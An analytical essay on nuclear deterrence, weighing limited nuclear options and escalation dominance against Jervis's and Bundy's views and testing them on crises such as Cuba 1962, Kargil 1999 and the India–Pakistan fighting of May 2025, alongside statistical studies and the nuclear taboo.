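Herman Kahn, a strategist who began at RAND, described escalation as a ladder with forty-four rungs, many of them well short of all-out war. A state that could fight better than its enemy on each rung would have *escalation dominance*, because the enemy could not improve its position by climbing. Kahn and the strategist Colin Gray also wanted the United States to invest in defences. They argued that a president who expected to lose most of the population could not convincingly threaten to escalate on an ally's behalf, but one who expected the country to survive might.

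NATO acted on part of this reasoning. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many troops in Europe as NATO. NATO planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war there, hoping to frighten Moscow into stopping. Anyone in the alliance who supported those plans must have thought that at least some nuclear use might not be suicidal.

Today's advocates point out that America's rivals appear to think in similar ways. The Heritage Foundation (2025) argues that Russia could use limited strikes to test whether NATO members would defend one another, and that China's idea of "effective control" involves escalating early to make an opponent retreat. It calls the belief that nuclear war can stay limited "not completely irrational", and cites Schelling, who had also asked whether every nuclear war must escalate. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026)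 concludes that the ability to retaliate massively may not be enough without credible options for a regional war.

*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, a May 2026 speech to the National War College, gives the current official version. Colby starts from mutual vulnerability, which he says rules out aiming for total victory. He rejects a strategy based mainly on punishment because a contest in bearing pain favours the side that cares more, and the United States may care less than its opponent about a war fought near the opponent's borders. He would instead stop the enemy from seizing and holding an ally's key territory, so that the enemy has to choose between accepting failure and escalating. Colby calls this choice the burden of escalation and wants to keep it on the other side.

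Most of this is a plan for conventional war. The nuclear part became public in August 2026, when Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, discussed a review of nuclear strategy at a conference in Omaha. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear use. The United States already has the B61-12 and a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, for its submarine-launched missiles, and the Navy plans to field a nuclear cruise missile by 2032. Colby argued that a president with only catastrophic options would probably refuse to use them. He added that he had no change of policy to announce (Breaking Defense, 2026).

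The best argument for limited options is that if deterrence fails, a government with no plans for keeping a nuclear war small will find it much harder to stop after the first explosion. Such plans may well fail, but if a limited reply gave even a one-in-five chance of ending the war before either side attacked cities, it might save tens of millions of people. Those who think escalation is nearly certain still have to say what a president should do after one small weapon has gone off.

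Advocates of limited nuclear options disagree about whether those options require superiority in larger weapons. Colby told the War College that escalation dominance was not realistically attainable against a major nuclear power. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes greater reliance on nuclear weapons, cites an NBC News report that the review would also give less weight to damage limitation. This alarmed congressional supporters of a larger arsenal, who believe that threats of limited use are credible only if the United States would come out ahead in a larger nuclear exchange.

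The third row of the table illustrates their argument. If the United States could cut its own losses in a general war from 1,000 to 300, it could accept a risk of about 3 per cent, while its enemy could accept only 1 per cent. But forces with that ability also give the enemy a reason to fire early, so they could make escalation more likely as well as less damaging to the United States.

Officials describe the limited options as a way to deter the other side from using nuclear weapons. Correll said the options would "raise the threshold" at which an adversary would consider using nuclear weapons in a regional war. Yet American policy still allows first use in extreme circumstances, including after some non-nuclear attacks, and neither man said whether the new weapons would be used only in response to a nuclear attack. Colby's earlier writing suggests a broader purpose. In 2014 he predicted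 that Washington might rely on nuclear weapons to make up for conventional inferiority in a war over Taiwan, and in 2022 he recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on targets that Beijing values.

### Jervis's reply

In his 1979 essay *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, Jervis defended what he called assured destruction against flexible response, whose supporters wanted options for many kinds of military contingency. He thought they had misunderstood nuclear deterrence by applying ideas from wars in which military superiority brought victory.

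Before nuclear weapons, a state that was stronger at the level where the fighting took place could expect to win there, so it made sense to match the enemy at each level. Under mutual vulnerability, the losing side can still raise the danger of general war, which the winning side has as much reason to fear. Having better small nuclear weapons does not protect the winning side's cities. The outcome depends on how much risk each side will run, and that depends mainly on what is at stake. On this view, escalation dominance, or superiority at each level of fighting, does not ensure victory, because fighting at any level can lead to general war.

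In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) revive this position against theorists who think a superior arsenal helps a state compel its rivals. According to an essay in *War on the Rocks*, the idea of escalation dominance keeps coming back because its logic is easy to grasp and because a generation of American officials had grown used to overwhelming superiority.

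Jervis's reply is a stronger objection to Kahn and Gray than to Colby, who has already given up on dominance and openly worries that the enemy may care more. Colby and Jervis still disagree about how well escalation can be controlled. Colby wants options that "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation", while Jervis thinks neither side can manage it well enough to stop being afraid.

One reason to side with Jervis is that the enemy has to recognise a limited strike as limited. The critics described in War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* doubt that the enemy could, and expect it to assume the worst. The low-yield W76-2 warhead flies on the same Trident missile as much larger warheads, so a radar operator would see the missile without knowing which warhead it carried. Supporters of limited options point out that the United States has had them before without disaster,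 but it has never used one against a nuclear-armed enemy, so its record is weak evidence of how such an enemy would react.

Colby himself said at the Omaha conference that he feared a regional war with local nuclear use more than a surprise attack on the United States. He warned that one side might have very little time and might mistake a military move for the start of a total attack, according to The Morung Express' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). His case for limited options depends on the risk of escalation being manageable, but by his own account a misreading could make it unmanageable within minutes.

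Having more nuclear options may also change how people judge each one. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports survey experiments in which 2,957 Americans considered a war with Iran. Each first chose between continuing a ground war and launching a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians, depending on the version. The researchers then offered them all three options together. They conclude that people appalled by the smaller strike may come to support it as a "lesser evil" when the larger one is also an option. The participants were members of the public, and the imagined target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the result does not show what a president would do against China. But a president whose options ranged from one small bomb to hundreds of warheads would be making the same kind of comparison.

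### Retaliation after deterrence has failed

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that all-out retaliation for a small attack can be rational, even though it looks irrational once the attack has happened. If a firm intention to retaliate makes an attack unlikely enough, he argued, it is rational to adopt that intention and therefore also rational to carry it out. Most people find this hard to accept at the moment of decision, because the benefit of the intention was that it might prevent the attack, and by then it has failed to do so.

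A limited reply is easier to justify because the victim still has cities to protect, and a small strike might persuade the attacker not to fire its remaining weapons. But it might also start a general war. The victim has to weigh the possible benefit against that risk, as the attacker did, and might reasonably decide to reply with conventional weapons or accept the loss.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought strategists expected too much of their theories. In the early 1980s he coined the term *existential deterrence* for the caution that nuclear arsenals produce simply by existing. He argued that as long as each side has large weapons that could survive an attack, uncertainty about what could happen will deter leaders, whatever doctrine either side has announced. The victim does not have to prove in advance that retaliating would be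 rational, as long as the attacker can't be sure it won't retaliate. A review of Bundy's history of nuclear decisions in the New York Review of Books notes his scepticism about the "fanciful" connections that people draw between levels of nuclear force and political results.

This is a good answer to an attacker who thinks he has proved that retaliation would be irrational. He would be staking his country on the victim agreeing with him within hours of the first nuclear explosion in war since 1945. The same point explains why a more detailed war plan might add little deterrence.

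Bundy's argument from uncertainty is a less complete answer to the break-even calculation. To deter an attack, the uncertainty has to amount to more than a 1 per cent chance of general war in the basic case, and more than 10 per cent when the attacker is losing a war that matters to him. The same uncertainty also affects the victim, who may let a small attack pass for fear of where a reply would lead. And the uncertainty exists only in the minds of leaders. At a meeting on NATO policy in December 1962, Kennedy said that there was no way to prevent escalation once a decision had been made to use nuclear weapons. A president who believes that will not fire even one small weapon unless he is prepared for general war, but one who trusts his staff's plan for keeping the war limited might fire it, even though the enemy arsenal is the same.

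## The record of crises between nuclear-armed rivals

Crises give the clearest evidence of what leaders believe about escalation, because officials taped some of their meetings and described others afterwards. The deterrence explanation should also work best in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, when leaders face a real prospect of retaliation. Four such crises are the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969, the Kargil war of 1999, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

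### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared to bomb and invade it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade and a private one to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

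The two sides' nuclear forces were very unequal. According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of how nuclear states use conventional threats against each other, the Soviet Union had only four working launch sites for intercontinental missiles in 1961. During the crisis, an adviser to McNamara calculated that the United States would have at least 483 nuclear weapons left after an all-out Soviet attack, even if it included strikes from Cuba. Khrushchev therefore faced almost certain retaliation, as the strong version of the deterrence explanation requires, but Kennedy had some chance of escaping the worst of any Soviet retaliation.

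Kennedy still feared the Soviet arsenal during the Cuban missile crisis. Preble and Ruiz quote him on 16 October, the first day of the crisis meetings, saying of the Soviets, "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway." He later told McNamara that the two dozen or so missiles thought to be in Cuba would by themselves have been "a substantial deterrent to me." These remarks support Waltz's view that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. They also fit Brodie's lower standard, under which deterrence can begin before vulnerability is mutual.

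On 19 October, Kennedy told his generals that he expected the Soviets to answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, which the West could not defend with conventional forces. That would leave him only one alternative, he said, "which is to fire nuclear weapons—which is a hell of an alternative." His caution rested partly on this fear that a Soviet reprisal in Berlin would force him to use nuclear weapons first. Khrushchev still wanted the West out of Berlin, but he was not seriously considering retaliating there. When a Soviet diplomat suggested answering an American attack on Cuba by putting pressure on the city, Khrushchev told him to keep that kind of advice to himself.

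Khrushchev's caution is easier to connect to American nuclear weapons. The best evidence comes from 1961, when he was demanding that Western troops leave West Berlin. He assumed that no Western statesman would be stupid enough to fight a nuclear war over the city. After Kennedy publicly committed to defending it, Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies, "War is possible. They can unleash it." He dropped the ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall.

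Fear of nuclear war shaped what both leaders were willing to do in the Cuban crisis, but each had other reasons to settle, so it is hard to tell how much that fear contributed to the outcome. The United States had overwhelming conventional forces nearby, and Khrushchev accepted the deal after receiving reports that an invasion was close. Kennedy gave up little by trading the Jupiter missiles, which were obsolete. Some of his advisers, including his brother Robert, also objected on moral grounds to a surprise air attack on a small country.

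### The Sino-Soviet border war, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and clashes along the border continued into the summer. The Soviet Union had about a thousand intercontinental missiles. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow. A theory that fear of a stronger arsenal restrains the weaker side would not predict that China would attack first.

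The Soviet Union apparently considered attacking China's nuclear sites but did not do so. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. *Threading the Needle* lists threats against Chinese nuclear forces among the means Moscow used to get China into border talks, which opened in October.

Deterrence could explain this restraint. Soviet planners could not be sure of finding every Chinese bomb, and the cities of the Soviet Far East were close to the border. But Soviet leaders left little record of fearing Chinese nuclear retaliation, and they had other good reasons to hold back. An attack could have led to an endless land war against a country of some 800 million people, and in its public warning that October, China stressed a war of resistance by its whole population. The Americans had made clear that they disapproved,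 and once China agreed to talk, the Soviets had part of what they wanted. Non-use in 1969 is consistent with the deterrence explanation but adds little support to it.

### Kargil, 1999

Early in 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. They occupied empty Indian mountain posts near Kargil and by May were 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory, overlooking a road that supplied Indian troops further north. India retook the main heights in June and early July. Pakistan then announced it would withdraw its remaining forces.

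Each country had an estimated eight warheads. India could deliver its warheads with several kinds of aircraft or with short-range missiles. Pakistan did not have enough warheads to hit every airfield those aircraft might use, and it had no satellite that could track the missiles. *Threading the Needle* therefore credits India with a strong retaliatory capability. It was strong in the sense that Pakistan could not have disarmed India, but eight warheads were far too few to hit the tens of targets that Glaser thought necessary to destroy a society.

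Indian leaders limited the war carefully. On 18 May the foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, was reluctant to use the air force because he feared escalation. A week later the prime minister allowed air strikes but forbade pilots to cross the Line of Control, even though crossing it would have made the Pakistani posts easier to cut off. *Just Like Yesterday?* concludes that fear of nuclear use probably contributed to India's restraint. India also had to worry that a wider war might lead to a launch Pakistan's leaders had not ordered, because Pakistan's command system gave officers below the top level some authority over nuclear weapons.

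George Fernandes, India's defence minister during the war, said in 2004 that if India had launched a nuclear strike, "Pakistan may have been completely wiped out." His confidence about retaliation, expressed five years after the war, does not show what Pakistani leaders feared at the time. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington in July worried about escalation and about losing. *Just Like Yesterday?* argues that diplomatic isolation and India's victories on the ground explain his withdrawal better than nuclear fear does. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, gives deterrence more credit, calling it the most convincing reason that the fighting never became a full-scale war.

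India also had a military reason to stay on its own side of the line, since it was winning there. The Indian army chief, V. P. Malik, recalled that the two countries came closest to a larger war in late May, when Indian attacks were failing. If India had lost the main ridge, its leaders would have had to choose between accepting the loss and widening the war, and Kargil would be a much better test of deterrence.

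### The fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them Indian tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India began attacking targets in Pakistan, and both sides used aircraft, missiles and drones until a ceasefire on 10 May. Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the fighting quickly grew to include Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan.

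By then each country had roughly 170 to 180 warheads, by most estimates, and a much better chance of retaliating after an attack than in 1999. On the last day of fighting, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that one was planned. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

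Modi publicly claimed that Pakistan's nuclear threats would not stop Indian attacks. His claim is weak evidence of whether he feared retaliation, since a leader who feared it would have good reason to say the same thing. American officials pressed both governments to stop, and each could tell its public that it had won. Nobody can say how much the nuclear arsenals contributed to the ceasefire until Indian and Pakistani records from those four days become available.

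### The stability–instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the standard account of the stability–instability paradox in 1965. He argued that rivals who knew they could not disarm each other would be less inhibited about starting a conventional war or using nuclear weapons in a limited way. The paradox therefore challenges the claim that mutual vulnerability prevents nuclear use, as well as the claim that it prevents war. Deng Xiaoping reached a similar conclusion about conventional war, suggesting that if both sides kept adding nuclear weapons, perhaps no one would dare to use them.

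The paradox also implies that an unstable nuclear balance should prevent small wars, because a rival that fears losing its weapons may fire them early. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a formal model in which a strong incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. If the model is right, making nuclear forces safer from attack also raises the risk of conventional war.

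Kargil is the usual example of the stability-instability paradox, but it does not closely match the stable balance Snyder described, because the two arsenals were small and new and nobody knew how a crisis between them would develop. Scholars also disagree about whether the bomb emboldened Pakistan. Mark Bell, one of the critics discussed in *Just Like Yesterday?*, thinks it did. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, rejects this reading, even though the operation came only a year after Pakistan's tests. India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither had nuclear weapons, so Pakistan wanted the territory before it had the bomb.

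The May 2025 conflict fits the paradox better. In 1999 India barred its pilots from crossing the Line of Control, but in 2025, when both arsenals were far larger and harder to destroy, it attacked deep inside Pakistan. However, India's conventional weapons had also improved. After militants attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India mobilised more than 500,000 troops for eight months and stood them down without attacking. *Threading the Needle* argues that India had no way to make quick gains while keeping the war small. A retired Indian admiral complained at the time that the three services had no helicopter able to fly low over rough country on a dark night. With accurate long-range missiles and drones, India might have attacked in 2002 as well, whatever the nuclear balance.

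These cases suggest that nuclear weapons do more to limit the size of a war than to prevent it from starting. This conclusion is tentative, because outside pressure and limited aims could have kept both wars small. It is also easy to exaggerate the protection nuclear weapons give an attacker. *Threading the Needle* counts thirteen attempts to coerce a nuclear-armed rival by threatening a limited conventional victory, only five of which succeeded.

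### Do nuclear pairs fight less?

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) statistically compared pairs of states year by year, grouping them by whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons. The odds of war fell sharply when both had them, but war and lesser military disputes were more likely when only one did. Rauchhaus took the combined results as support for the stability–instability paradox, because nuclear weapons seemed to prevent large wars while allowing smaller conflicts.

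In their 2015 article *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-analysed whether pairs of nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight each other. They pointed out that earlier work implied such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. An estimate that large is suspect, because standard regression methods can produce one when a category contains so few wars that the data don't limit the estimate's size. Using methods they considered more appropriate, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict.

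Nuclear weapons may reduce the risk of war even if a study finds that nuclear-armed pairs are "not significantly less likely" to fight. The most widely used dataset of wars, which requires 1,000 battle deaths, contains only one war between nuclear-armed states, the Kargil War. With so few events, the data can fit either a large effect or a small one. The choice of comparison group can also hide an effect, because most pairs of states, such as Bolivia and Finland, would never fight each other with or without nuclear weapons, whereas countries that build the bomb tend to have dangerous enemies. A nuclear-armed pair that fights as often as an average pair may therefore be fighting much less than it would without nuclear weapons.

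Results also depend on what researchers count as conflict. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) include indirect conflicts, such as backing opposite sides in someone else's war, and find that nuclear pairs are significantly more likely to engage in them. This supports the paradox, although it means some of the fighting moved to other countries. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more restrained in using violence, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on the number of crises.

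### Does the larger arsenal win?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in 2013 that fear of retaliation restrains the side with fewer nuclear weapons more. He reasoned that a state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can take greater risks and is more likely to get its way. His data contain 52 observations, which South Asian Voices traces to 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, four of them in South Asia. He found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a later chapter based on the same number of observations, reports that this side was more than ten times as likely to achieve its basic goals.

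The 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted twice, once from each side. If the United States won a crisis against the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union cannot also have won it, so the second observation adds no independent information. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but *Survivability not Superiority*, an unpublished draft by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), found an error in how his data grouped the pairs.

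| Version of Kroenig's main test | p-value for nuclear superiority |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.003 |
| With the grouping error corrected | 0.039 |
| With a further correction for the small sample | 0.072 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if no link existed, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. After both corrections, Kroenig's result narrowly missed that threshold. Higgins and colleagues had not yet changed any of his historical judgements, some of which were doubtful. For instance, he had included France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had tested a bomb but had no usable weapons. Higgins and colleagues found that having a secure second-strike capability predicted success more reliably than having more weapons, as one would expect if the deterrence explanation were right. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

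Even the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known case, is hard to classify. Kroenig counted only a clear victory as success and treated compromise, stalemate and defeat as failure. Whether Kennedy won or compromised depends on how much weight one gives to his secret promise to remove Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

In the same issue of the journal, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann instead studied compellent threats, which are demands, backed by force, that another state change its behaviour. Using a dataset of about 210 such threats between 1918 and 2001, they found that nuclear weapons did not make the threats more successful. Preble and Ruiz cite figures from Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book showing that nuclear-armed states succeeded 16 per cent of the time when facing opponents without nuclear weapons, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded 33 per cent of the time.

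In an online debate that year, Kroenig called Sechser and Fuhrmann's results bizarre because some of their tests implied that weaker states were better at coercion. He also acknowledged that the two studies had measured different things. A state that successfully resists a demand can count as a winner in his data, but Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at the state making the demand. Nuclear superiority could therefore help a country resist demands without helping it impose its own, in which case both findings could be right.

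All these studies have a selection problem, because the factors that affect a crisis's outcome also affect leaders' decisions about whether to enter it. For example, a strong nuclear state might have 100 disputes with much weaker states. In 90 of them, the weaker state gives in before a crisis begins. In the other ten, it cares enough about the issue to refuse, and it wins half the time. A researcher who studied only those ten crises would conclude that nuclear superiority made no difference, although it had already settled the other 90 disputes.

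In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin find that superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are similar in size but gives no advantage when one is far larger. They argue that this is because only the most determined weak states let a dispute with a far stronger rival become a crisis. But Suh (2022), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, finds that having the larger arsenal does not make a nuclear opponent less likely to start a crisis. If superiority settles disputes before they become crises, it apparently does not do so reliably enough to have a detectable effect on how often opponents start them.

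### Near-accidents and luck

On 27 October 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. When Kennedy heard about the U-2, he said, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." The United States also went ahead with a scheduled test of an intercontinental missile during the crisis. A Soviet officer could have mistaken either event for the start of an attack.

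That same day, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts from the submarine's crew, the captain had lost contact with Moscow, believed that war might have started and wanted the torpedo made ready. In these accounts, another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Others aboard remembered a less dramatic exchange. If the first version is right, the decision whether to use a nuclear weapon rested with officers whom neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could reach.

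The objection from luck is that such a day is poor evidence for deterrence, even though nobody used a nuclear weapon. If the outcome depended on which officer happened to be aboard a submarine, it does not show that the leaders' fear of retaliation was enough to prevent a nuclear attack.

The number of crises is also too small to rule out luck. If each of Kroenig's 20 crises carried the same independent 1 per cent risk of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them without nuclear use was about 82 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk per crisis, the chance was about 36 per cent, and at 10 per cent it was still about one in eight. The record is good evidence against a risk of 20 or 30 per cent per crisis, but it does not establish that the risk was small.

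Defenders of deterrence reply that the accidents did not lead to war because leaders were cautious. An accident leads to war only if someone acts on the worst interpretation of it. Also on 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down a different U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to bomb the missile site if this happened, but he decided to wait. Suppose that a serious accident occurs in half of all crises. If leaders go to war after one accident in five, the chance of getting through 20 crises without war is about 12 per cent. If they are so afraid of retaliation that they go to war after only one in a hundred, the chance is about 90 per cent. If leaders were very cautious, we would expect a long list of accidents without a war.

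*Just Like Yesterday?* develops a version of this reply. Leaders often know little about how their own forces operate until a crisis teaches them, and what they learn makes them more careful as war gets closer. The weakness of this argument is that it requires leaders to have too little control to prevent dangerous accidents but enough to stop the fighting that might follow. The fear that makes leaders cautious also makes them put their forces on alert so that the weapons will survive an attack, which creates more chances for an accident. The reply is convincing for the shot-down U-2, where Kennedy could decide not to bomb a missile site, but much less convincing for the submarine B-59, where he could not control what happened on board.

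### Fear or taboo?

A leader who fears retaliation and one who thinks nuclear weapons are wrong may both refrain from using them, but they should differ in other ways.

| Question | If leaders feared retaliation | If leaders had internalised a taboo | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did they talk about? | Enemy weapons and how the war might spread | The wrongness of using the bomb | Kennedy talked about Soviet weapons and Berlin. Evidence from the other cases is much thinner. |
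| Did they limit conventional fighting? | Yes, because it could turn nuclear | Not for that reason | India kept its pilots behind the line in 1999 but attacked deep inside Pakistan in 2025. |
| Would they threaten or prepare nuclear use? | Yes, if it might deter the enemy | Rarely, and with reluctance | The Soviet Union hinted at it in 1969. Pakistan reportedly made some of its nuclear forces more ready in 1999. |
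| Did restraint depend on the enemy's arsenal? | Yes | No | Kennedy held back against a much smaller force. There are too few cases to find a pattern. |

On balance, the crisis record favours fear of retaliation as the explanation for non-use, mostly because of what Kennedy wrote to General Lucius Clay during the Berlin crisis of 1961: "we shall have to use nuclear weapons in the end, if all else fails". A president who regarded nuclear use as unthinkable would not have written that, although one who found it horrifying might have. But when he called firing nuclear weapons a "hell of an alternative" a year later, he could have meant that the Soviets would retaliate, that millions of people would die at his order, or both.

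Silence about nuclear use is even harder to interpret. If no one in the Indian cabinet proposed a nuclear attack in 1999, the ministers may have thought it immoral or too obviously dangerous to discuss. They also had no military need for one. None of the four crises became the kind of emergency that Schelling had in mind, so all four are weak tests of both explanations.

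## Non-use when the target could not retaliate

Nuclear-armed states have mostly fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation in Regional Conflicts*, counted ten significant wars of this kind up to 1991, five of them started by the side without the bomb. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union gave up in Afghanistan, and neither used a nuclear weapon. If fear of retaliation fully explained non-use, we would expect nuclear weapons to have been used in wars like these.

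Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, based her case against the deterrence explanation on wars in which the target could not retaliate. She searched the records of American decisions for two kinds of reasoning. If only material interests mattered, officials should have talked about targets, stockpiles and escalation. If a taboo mattered, some of them should also have said that using the bomb was wrong (a substantive effect, in her terms) or that other people would punish them for it (an instrumental effect). She claims only that no explanation of non-use is complete without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of it.

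### The American monopoly, 1945–49

For four years after Hiroshima, no country could have answered an American atomic attack in kind. President Truman was still uneasy about the weapon almost at once. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he halted atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible". Tannenwald (2005) adds in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that Truman later refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs and put them under a civilian commission. Truman explained that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

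Few Americans shared his unease. About 86 per cent approved of the bombings shortly after the war, and the air force planned to bomb enemy cities the same way in future.

The years of the American nuclear monopoly are a weak test of deterrence, because the United States fought no war in them. The Soviet army could also have answered an atomic attack by overrunning Western Europe. Fear of nuclear retaliation therefore cannot explain American restraint in these years, but fear of conventional retaliation might.

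### Korea, 1950–53

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. When Chinese troops entered the war in force that November, the American-led army faced possible defeat. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons for not using atomic bombs. They had too few to divert any from Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that the bomb would no longer deter anyone if it failed to decide the battle.

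Diplomats had other worries. A State Department official wrote that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", so using it would harm American interests more than conventional bombing that did the same damage. When Truman let slip to reporters that use of the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

Truman also had his own objections. His advisers considered destroying a large dam on the Yalu River, and the air force chief of staff flew over it and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which barely scarred it. He reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. But he had not ruled out nuclear use entirely, since in April 1951 Washington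 authorised General Matthew Ridgway to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, regarded the bomb as "simply another weapon in our arsenal". Seven times that spring, the National Security Council discussed using it. Eisenhower suggested the area around Kaesong as a target and agreed with Dulles that they had to destroy the "tabu". On 31 March Dulles conceded that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb".

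Dulles's remarks are Tannenwald's best evidence. He was speaking in private to people who mostly wanted more freedom to use the weapons, so he had no motive to invent a constraint. Yet within two months the council had approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China the following year. Under the plan, American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons. A few weeks later China accepted terms for a truce. Tannenwald concludes that the emerging taboo gained time by preventing casual use of the bomb. That seems fair, but nobody knows whether the taboo would have stopped the attack if the talks had failed.

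### Vietnam

By the mid-1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and was fighting an enemy in Vietnam that had none. McGeorge Bundy thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges, railways and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the actual war caused. He said that fear of Russian or Chinese warheads had mattered "very little, if at all" in the American decision not to use them.

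Officials did worry about escalation, but mostly about a larger war with China that the United States might be able to win only by using nuclear weapons. In one memorandum to President Johnson, Under Secretary of State George Ball gave two reasons for not using nuclear weapons against the Chinese. Their use would create almost irresistible pressure for a major Soviet involvement, and it would expose the United States to the charge that it used such weapons only against people who were not white. Fear and moral pressure are hard to separate when documents like this one cite both.

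In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, described to State Department planners a hypothetical weapon in which a nuclear explosion would hurl metal projectiles at the enemy, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. They rejected it unanimously. He then suggested setting off the explosion in the United States, and they rejected that too. They evidently objected to exploding a nuclear device in war, whatever it did to the target.

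Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defense for much of the Vietnam War, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had nothing to do with the decision not to use nuclear weapons. He said that using them was "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable". Tannenwald finds his claim about world opinion implausible, given how much public opinion shaped the rest of the war.

President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan to bomb North Vietnamese cities, mine harbours and possibly use nuclear weapons on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after mass protests that October. Tannenwald counts this as a case of the taboo restraining a president who did not share it. But most of Duck Hook was conventional, and the protesters opposed the war as a whole, so they might have stopped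 the plan even without a nuclear option.

### The Falklands, Afghanistan and the Gulf

When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain sent a fleet that carried nuclear depth bombs, perhaps only because there was no time to unload them. According to Paul, the Argentine junta had considered and dismissed the possibility of a British nuclear attack, because it expected that Britain would not want to provoke international anger and that the superpowers would intervene. Britain retook the islands in ten weeks with conventional forces and never came close to needing nuclear weapons.

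Paul argues that states that attack a nuclear power get much of their confidence from the taboo. In his other main case, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, Egypt's judgment of how much Israel had at stake is a simpler explanation that fits at least as well. Israel reportedly had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons. Egypt's leaders planned to fight only for part of the occupied Sinai, and they expected Israel to use nuclear weapons only if its heartland was in grave danger. They could have reached the same conclusion about an enemy with no moral inhibitions.

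The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for almost a decade and then withdrew. Paul suggests that its leaders may have feared upsetting the nuclear balance with the United States and losing the support of smaller countries. Guerrillas scattered through mountains were also poor targets, and the Soviet Union could survive losing the war. Much less evidence has been published about what Soviet leaders considered than about what American leaders did.

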